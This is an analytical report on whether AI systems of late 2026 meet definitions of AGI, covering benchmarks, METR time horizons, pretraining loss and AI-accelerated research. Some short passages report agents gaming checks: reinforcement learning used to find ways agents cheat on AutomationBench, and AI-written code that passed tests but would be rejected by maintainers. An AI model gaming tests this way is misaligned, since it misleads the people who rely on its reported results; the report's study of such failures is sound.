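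Driverless cars compare much better with humans. Waymo compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo maps each area in detail before carrying passengers there, whereas many people can drive reasonably well in a city they have never seen. Its staff can also advise a car remotely when it meets something confusing. The comparison therefore shows that the whole service is safer than human drivers in places Waymo has chosen.

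Software can choose laboratory experiments for robots to carry out. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and the software revised the recipes when X-ray measurements showed that they had failed. People had built the laboratory for this one kind of chemistry and selected the targets from a database of calculated materials. Other chemists examined the published data and argued that the robots had carried out the recipes correctly but the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that none of the materials was new.

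### Why ability differs among the channels

Software gives the fastest feedback. A developer can train agents on thousands of copies of a simulated company without affecting real customers. Shepard and Salimans ran reinforcement learning on AutomationBench to find ways agents could cheat. Fast feedback probably helps to explain how the best score rose from 9.9 to 56.3 per cent in seven months. In a real shop, it takes a month to find out whether a month's decisions were good, and nobody can rerun the month with different prices.

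Training data also prepares models better for persuasion than for physical tasks. Pretraining includes enormous numbers of written arguments, but the web contains almost no records of the forces and joint movements involved in opening a drawer. Robot makers have to collect that data with real machines, which is why gathering 400 hours from 100 homes was a substantial effort. Hardware also limits robots, since even one that understands a drawer perfectly needs a hand that can grip the handle.

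Mistakes in the physical world can also do serious harm. An agent can send a thousand wrong emails in a simulation for a few dollars, but a self-driving car can't learn to avoid pedestrians by trial and error on public roads. Waymo spent years testing with safety drivers, using simulation and restricting where its cars operated. Its record shows that present AI can surpass people at a physical task even when errors are dangerous, at least if engineers can concentrate on that task for long enough. This approach would be far too slow for a household robot if each chore needed a programme of that size.

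The length of the task may matter as much as the channel. The persuasive conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and most taxi rides aren't much longer. Each one starts afresh, so an error in one doesn't carry over into the next. An office task or a business requires an agent to remember what it has done, notice what has changed and correct its own mistakes, and XLANG Lab found agents weak at all three. Claude did keep up a long project on the Riemann hypothesis, but an expert guided it and a program checked the proof. Mistakes in a business can take longer to discover, since a shopkeeper who sets a bad price may not find out until the accounts are done.

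## By which definitions of AGI do present systems already qualify?

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested more tentatively that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

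In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. When a reporter at the launch asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word had become more of a mission or a spirit, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

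Huang had made a looser claim in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be until an AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. "I think it's now," Huang said, adding that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, as Kahn reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

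A brief success of this kind could be luck. If each of 100,000 agents had a one in 100,000 chance of launching a billion-dollar app, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, even though almost all of them would fail. Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Readers can still check his claim against definitions other people have written.

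### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system must do most kinds of valuable work better than people, without constant direction.

If all paid work counts, present systems clearly don't qualify. Nursing, building, cooking and cleaning are a large part of the economy, and robots can do very little of this work in unfamiliar places. Present systems come closer to meeting the charter's definition if only work at a computer counts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and needed about 40 minutes for each task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous model. But the best agents fully complete fewer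 than half of OSWorld's long tasks, a rate that would be unacceptable in an office worker.

Autonomy is a weak point as well. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent rate. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, says GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own lost $62,000 in its first four months, 虎嗅网 reports, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave too readily.

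Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so investors who expected AI to add five points to growth would push them up by about five. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong about what AI can already do.

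OpenAI also once had a purely financial definition. The Information reported that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was far from that figure in 2025, when it lost money, and the companies have since replaced the clause with a fixed term. Profit is a poor measure of ability, because a brilliant system might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones, and a narrow program that placed advertisements might earn a fortune.

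### All human cognitive abilities

Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, reasoning that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence. Shane Legg's definition is easier to meet because it requires a system to do only the cognitive things that people can typically do. Under both definitions, a system can't make up for a missing ability by being exceptionally good at something else.

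Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties offer one way to apply this standard. As Kahn describes their proposal, a system would have to match at least the median person on every one of them. In March 2026 models did far worse than average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. The models of late 2026 are better, but their mistakes with simple pictures in Humanity's First Exam raise doubts about their perception. Hassabis expects more than the median, since he counts Einstein's ability to produce general relativity among "all" human abilities. Present systems don't meet his definition and probably don't meet Legg's.

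### Efficient learning of new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argues that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by what it already knows. When he launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Six months later, Astra scored almost perfectly when it could keep its reasoning between moves. In that run, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels.

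This is the best case that a present system meets a serious definition of AGI. Judging by these games, Astra learns at least as efficiently as people. But the ARC Prize Foundation warns that the result isn't proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The action count also leaves out any practice on similar games during training, so it doesn't show how fast Astra would learn from the same starting point as a person.

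While playing, Astra wrote itself compact notes in its own notation, recording the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called this a vindication of his long campaign for AI that builds explicit models of the world. But 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discards each notation after use, so it learns well within a task but doesn't build on the notation in later ones.

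Chollet has also suggested that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Humanity's First Exam, written in mid-2026, consists largely of such tasks, so by that standard AGI had not arrived at that time.

### Ten abilities from human psychometrics

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, scores systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test results vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, is divided into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2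 points each. Testers set tasks for each narrow ability, judge the answers and add up the points, and a system must score all 100 to count as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
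| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already scored the full 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proves famous conjectures would score no higher. In August 2026, the definition's official website listed only these two models. Newer ones would presumably do better at reasoning and vision, but none can pass 90 points without some long-term memory storage. To earn points for memory storage, a system has to remember a story's plot after a delay, or keep applying a correction that a user made earlier.

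Many products now imitate memory by saving notes and reading them back, but people disagree about whether that counts as memory. *A Definition of AGI* tries to rule out workarounds, so saved notes would probably earn few points. Brockman told Stratechery that how a system remembers is a detail as long as it learns from people and adapts to them. He was struck by how far models had come just by writing things down. People with failing memories also rely on notes, though they are usually worse off than people who can remember.

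Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, objects that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how abilities vary together, not how many there are. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer therefore treated 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

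The strength of a general factor is the share of the variation in scores that a single weighted combination of the tests accounts for. If four tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share is (1 + 3*r*)/4. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation on four benchmarks was 0.90, which gives a share of about 92 per cent, the figure Krakauer found. For people, the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent. Among models released from September 2024, the average correlation dropped to 0.43 and the share to 64 per cent. The formula gives 57 per cent because it assumes equal correlations, and these were unequal. Krakauer attributes the fall to models that specialise in reasoning, which outperformed other models by more on some tests than on others.

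The fall is uncertain because only four models in the last period had results on all four benchmarks, and Krakauer calls the findings provisional. The high earlier figure may also reflect little more than models improving over time. Similarly, newer cars are faster, safer and more economical, so those qualities would correlate across a century of cars even if they were otherwise unrelated.

A general factor is also a property of a group of models. If every model got full marks on every test, scores wouldn't vary and there would be no general factor, although each model would be as able as the tests could show. Krakauer's method therefore can't establish whether Astra is an AGI. The criticism does expose a gap in the psychometric score, though, because a total of 57 doesn't show whether a model's abilities work together. Two models with the same total could differ greatly in how well they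 handle a problem that needs several abilities at once.

### Lists of proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades and concluded that none of them is generally accepted. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. It also considered Steve Wozniak's coffee test and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. Several of the tests require a robot, and nobody has tested Astra directly on some of the others.

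The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within days of the AGI claims. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form that a computer could check, but many readers took the solution as further evidence of Astra's abilities. A company's combined achievements might look general even if no single system it has built is general.

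In December 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, drew up their own list of ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes their bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by then. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning. They left out physical tasks, and they allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of tailoring per task, but not ten completely separate systems.

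| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; understand a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |

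On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That claim is hard to defend in December. The last task requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Astra has already done this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so present models should be able to do much of the task. Some of the year's mathematical results may also be important enough to count as discoveries, though the bet requires "paradigm-shifting" ones made with little or no human involvement. To win the bet, an AI must complete at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discoveries, because the other seven tasks aren't enough.

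This makes the bet a much harder test than the psychometric definition. Hardly any adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, although Roytburg presents the ten tasks as things a well-educated adult can do. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then answered Huang with the list from the bet. The list is ten months older than the definition, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that a system could fail the bet and still match an educated adult.

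### The case that human-level AI is already here

In Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made the most serious published argument that AI has reached the human level. They argued that general intelligence means enough breadth and depth, and doesn't require perfection or every ability that any human has, since no individual could meet such a requirement. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do. The essay applies the same standard to language models and calls their conversation, examination results and research "a cascade of evidence".

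The argument is reasonable against anyone who demands more of a machine than of a person. It has become stronger since February, because models have solved problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term, has also said that AGI is here, according to Semafor.

The philosopher Edward Feser replied that the essay never seriously defines intelligence, so it can't explain how to detect it. In a passage that *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes, Feser calls the evidence a stale appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. He argues that the test addresses what would lead us to call a machine intelligent instead of what would make it intelligent.

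Feser's objection matters a great deal if "intelligence" refers to an inner quality such as understanding. It matters less for a definition based on results, because a simulated proof, unlike a simulated storm, is the real thing if it is valid. A more practical objection to the essay is that its argument depends heavily on how much breadth counts as "enough". People who lack some abilities can usually still look after themselves, keep a job and learn from last week's mistakes. Models that surpass them at mathematics often can't, so it isn't obvious that the models' gaps are as harmless.

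### Why the disputes have grown

虎嗅网 concludes from this disagreement that if a system had really crossed the threshold, the argument would be over. This reasoning has some merit, because a system that met every definition would leave little to argue about, and Astra plainly doesn't meet them all.

But disputes over a definition can also grow because the target is close. When every program was narrow, none met any definition of AGI, so it made no practical difference which one people used. The choice matters once a system meets some definitions but not others. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". Similarly, few astronomers needed an exact definition of a planet until 2005, when they found Eris, an object about the size of Pluto. The following year they voted for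 a definition that excluded both. The argument was fierce, but nobody took it to show that the idea of a planet was incoherent, or doubted that Jupiter was one.

### Forming theories and manipulating reality

Present systems don't qualify under the two-ability definition either, this time because they are worse than a typical adult at manipulating reality. They can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, organise a house move or hold down a job for years, all of which a typical adult can do. The best of them probably do surpass a typical adult at forming theories. They work out the rules of unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do, and have found mathematical ideas that no typical adult could.

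Present systems do not meet the expert standard, which is the more natural reading, on either ability. The best systems outdo leading mathematicians on some problems posed by people, but not at choosing questions or, on Epoch AI's evidence, at interpreting a mixed set of research results. They out-argue champion debaters in a text chat, but nobody has shown that they can run a company as well as a good manager.

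Astra rates higher under Chollet's definition than under the two-ability definition. Chollet's definition measures learning, which a small game can test fairly, while the two-ability definition also requires results where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. The psychometric definition underrates present systems' theorising, since a model with no long-term memory of its own loses 10 points even if its notes are good enough for months of research on a single problem. But a system could also score 100 without ever producing a theory that was new to science, because the standard is a well-educated adult, and such adults hardly ever produce one.

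A future system could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter without being an AGI in this report's sense. Most paid work consists of applying what somebody already knows, so reliable office agents and capable robots might outperform people at most of it while scientists still did all the important theorising. Such systems would transform the economy and meet the charter's definition, but they would not surpass humans at forming theories. Conversely, a system that made better discoveries than any scientist and ran organisations better than any executive would be an AGI in this report's sense even if it were poor at perceiving music. It would not qualify under the psychometric definition, because it would lose points for that weakness.

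## Could more of the present methods be enough?

Present systems don't meet the two-ability definition, but they have improved very fast, and developers can keep using the methods that improved them. The argument that these methods could lead to AGI has four steps. Pretraining rewards a model for understanding whatever produced its training text. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check turns that understanding into reasoning and action. Longer reasoning and teams of agents let a model take on bigger problems. AI then speeds up AI research, so further improvements arrive sooner.

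### Learning about the world from text

Suppose a model has to predict the number that a file of program code gives as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. A model that has learned only that small numbers are common in such places might give the right answer, 21, a probability of 1 per cent, for a penalty of 4.6. A model that does the calculation can give it a probability near 100 per cent, for a penalty near zero. Pretraining to predict text therefore rewards learning to calculate. In the same way, predicting a patient's test results rewards some understanding of the disease.

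Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this idea in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He thinks that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later techniques, including reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. OpenAI tracks pretraining by the model's loss (the average logarithmic penalty per token) on some of the company's own code that it keeps out of the training data.

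| Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a 2026 model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

These differences add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the actual passage about 10 billion times as probable.

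In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next range in about five months, instead of more than three years at the old rate.

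Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removed a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss, the first increase would lower it by 0.05, from 0.50 to 0.45, and the second by 0.045, to 0.405.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fairly mundane explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, the sevenfold pace can't last, because the backlog of research will run out. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, only twice the slow rate. OpenAI also attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing,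 and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

A bigger problem for the first step is that the loss leaves out so much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss.

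OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to the METR estimates in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Almost all of that ninetyfold gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

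Pachocki concedes that reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering the loss, and that nobody could have told in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. We therefore can't tell from the loss whether the next fall will bring better theories or only better code. The networks that predicted orbits accurately did so without finding Newton's law, so better prediction doesn't always bring better theories.

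### Training on answers a program can check

A pretrained model continues a text much as its human writers would have, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including methods that nobody has written down, so it could plausibly make a model more capable than the people it learned from.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. Progress sped up on three of them around when reasoning models appeared, but continued at a steady rate on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning transferred poorly even from one kind of programming to another.

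The acceleration could also be temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of GPT-5, argued that companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and that the boost might end once it reached the level of pretraining. More than a year later, METR's measurements show no slowdown.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where no program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how quickly people and organisations change will matter more for AI's effects.

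METR has found the gap in its own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, work can pass an automatic check without being good. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

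Developers could replace the program with human experts or AI judges. Experts are slow and expensive. AI judges are fast, but if they rate AI work above better human work, as the models in Epoch AI's research tasks did, training would reinforce that bias. The most reliable way to judge a new research direction is by its results, which may take ten years to appear.

Still, METR reported in its November update that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Some skills learned on checkable problems, such as noticing a contradiction or abandoning an approach that isn't working, probably carry over to these tasks. It is uncertain whether judgement will improve enough this way or whether the gap will keep widening.

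### More time and more agents

A model that reasons for longer can try another approach when one fails, and several agents can do this in parallel. For a proof, one correct attempt among many is enough, because a proof checker will identify it. Generating twenty proposals for a laboratory's next project helps less, because somebody still has to recognise the best one.

Spending more on agents has also brought diminishing returns. METR (2026) finds that agents outperform people when both have small budgets but do worse when both have large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make the training 1 per cent faster,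 so $10,000 should buy about 4 per cent. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, the two best agents made it about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster.

The person who maintains the contest thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that many weren't very original. The human estimate is very uncertain, and companies have since released models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two best in the test. If agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, people would no longer be the better choice above a certain budget.

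### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure tracks models' progress on long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, in human time, at which a model would succeed half the time. That length is the model's time horizon, which measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

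In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, or about 2.6 more doublings. If the trend holds and the tasks are representative, public models would reach a one-month horizon in nine to ten months, around September 2027. In 2025, METR projected that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

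Individual estimates are imprecise. Lee notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a range that takes models over a year to cross at the current pace. *How to game the METR plot* reports that an earlier version of the test had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, and that these were mostly cybersecurity and machine learning tasks of the kind AI companies were training their models to do.

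The tasks also differ from most jobs in ways that METR acknowledges and Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task in the original set, the tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

OpenAI's internal data suggests slower progress. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. At that pace, agents would reach a one-month horizon on OpenAI's tasks in 2029 rather than 2027.

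The same curve suggests that the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, but it agrees with Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which estimates 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 at Google. Naam calculates that projections based on METR's chart overstate these lengths by factors of 33 and 41.

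A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would only cause a delay of 18 months at METR's pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Agents at OpenAI have become much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, and an agent that acts unsupervised has to be dependable.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Experts can finish some tasks in their field up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so a job that METR counts as 20 hours might count as two at OpenAI. That alone could explain most of the difference at the 50 per cent level. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

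### AI research that speeds itself up

The last step of the argument matters most, because faster research could shorten every other delay. The best evidence for this step comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that using AI in research may account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

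METR had unusually deep access, but readers can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the acceleration that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak to help much at the time. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it a year later. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

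If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up too, since its researchers use agents heavily. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Yet OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. That is only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's estimate of the frontier trend since late 2024, which is 14 points a year.

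People at OpenAI still supply most of the key ideas. Its post-training and safety specialists credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed theirs together with an agent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents. That implies that agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive, but the estimate is based on researchers' beliefs rather than their measured output.

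Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown with the models that followed Argon, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted help that the October figures didn't include.

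Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress need not keep accelerating. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next improvement of the same size requires three times as much research, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If it requires one and a half times as much research, it takes three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers continued acceleration more likely than before but far from inevitable. A shortage of computing power didn't hold back the recent doubling, which rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

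Work that is hard to automate is another possible limit. If agents did 80 per cent of research instantly and the rest took people as long as it does now, research would go only five times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI seldom did high-level planning. Anyone who expects present methods to be enough must also expect them to automate that planning.

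### Waiting for physical experiments

AI research is easier to speed up than most sciences because its experiments run on computers and their results can often be measured by a number, such as the loss. A plant scientist might spend two months designing a trial and analysing the results, and ten months growing the crop. An AI system that did the design and analysis instantly would only cut the trial from twelve months to ten. The scientist could grow more varieties at once, but any trial that depends on the results of the last harvest would still have to wait for it.

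This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform biology or engineering as fast as it has mathematics, but it is a weaker objection to AGI itself. The definition compares a system with humans, who have to wait for the same crops. A system could surpass them by choosing better trials or learning more from each one. Some discoveries, such as Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, may need no new experiments.

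Slow feedback could be a bigger obstacle to learning to act, as it seems to be in business. Simulations help only where their designers already know how the world will respond.

Computing power also depends on chip factories. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that AI chips used about 15 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before the industry would have to build more plants. The group expected growth in training computation to slow by about 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

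### How forecasts have turned out

So far, people who expected slow progress have made the larger errors. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction in other fields, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

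Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Models also reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September, although Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted only 32 per cent by the end of the year.

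Forecasts about AI research have erred in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to accelerate progress by much. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right about Anthropic, all three were too cautious.

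Optimists' forecasts have been furthest off on unsupervised work. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, depicted AI completing software tasks several months long by about now. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks agents can reliably complete inside AI companies. *AI 2027* did warn that performance on real work might lag behind benchmarks.

Sceptics have therefore done worst on questions with a definite answer, such as what a system will score on a test. Revenue growth suggests that the gains extend beyond benchmarks, because customers pay for work they can use, but they may also pay well for an assistant that somebody has to supervise. The record is a good reason to expect systems to solve the next hard benchmark sooner than predicted, but it is much weaker evidence about when a system will choose its own research questions well or run a company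 without help.

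## What do critics think present methods lack?

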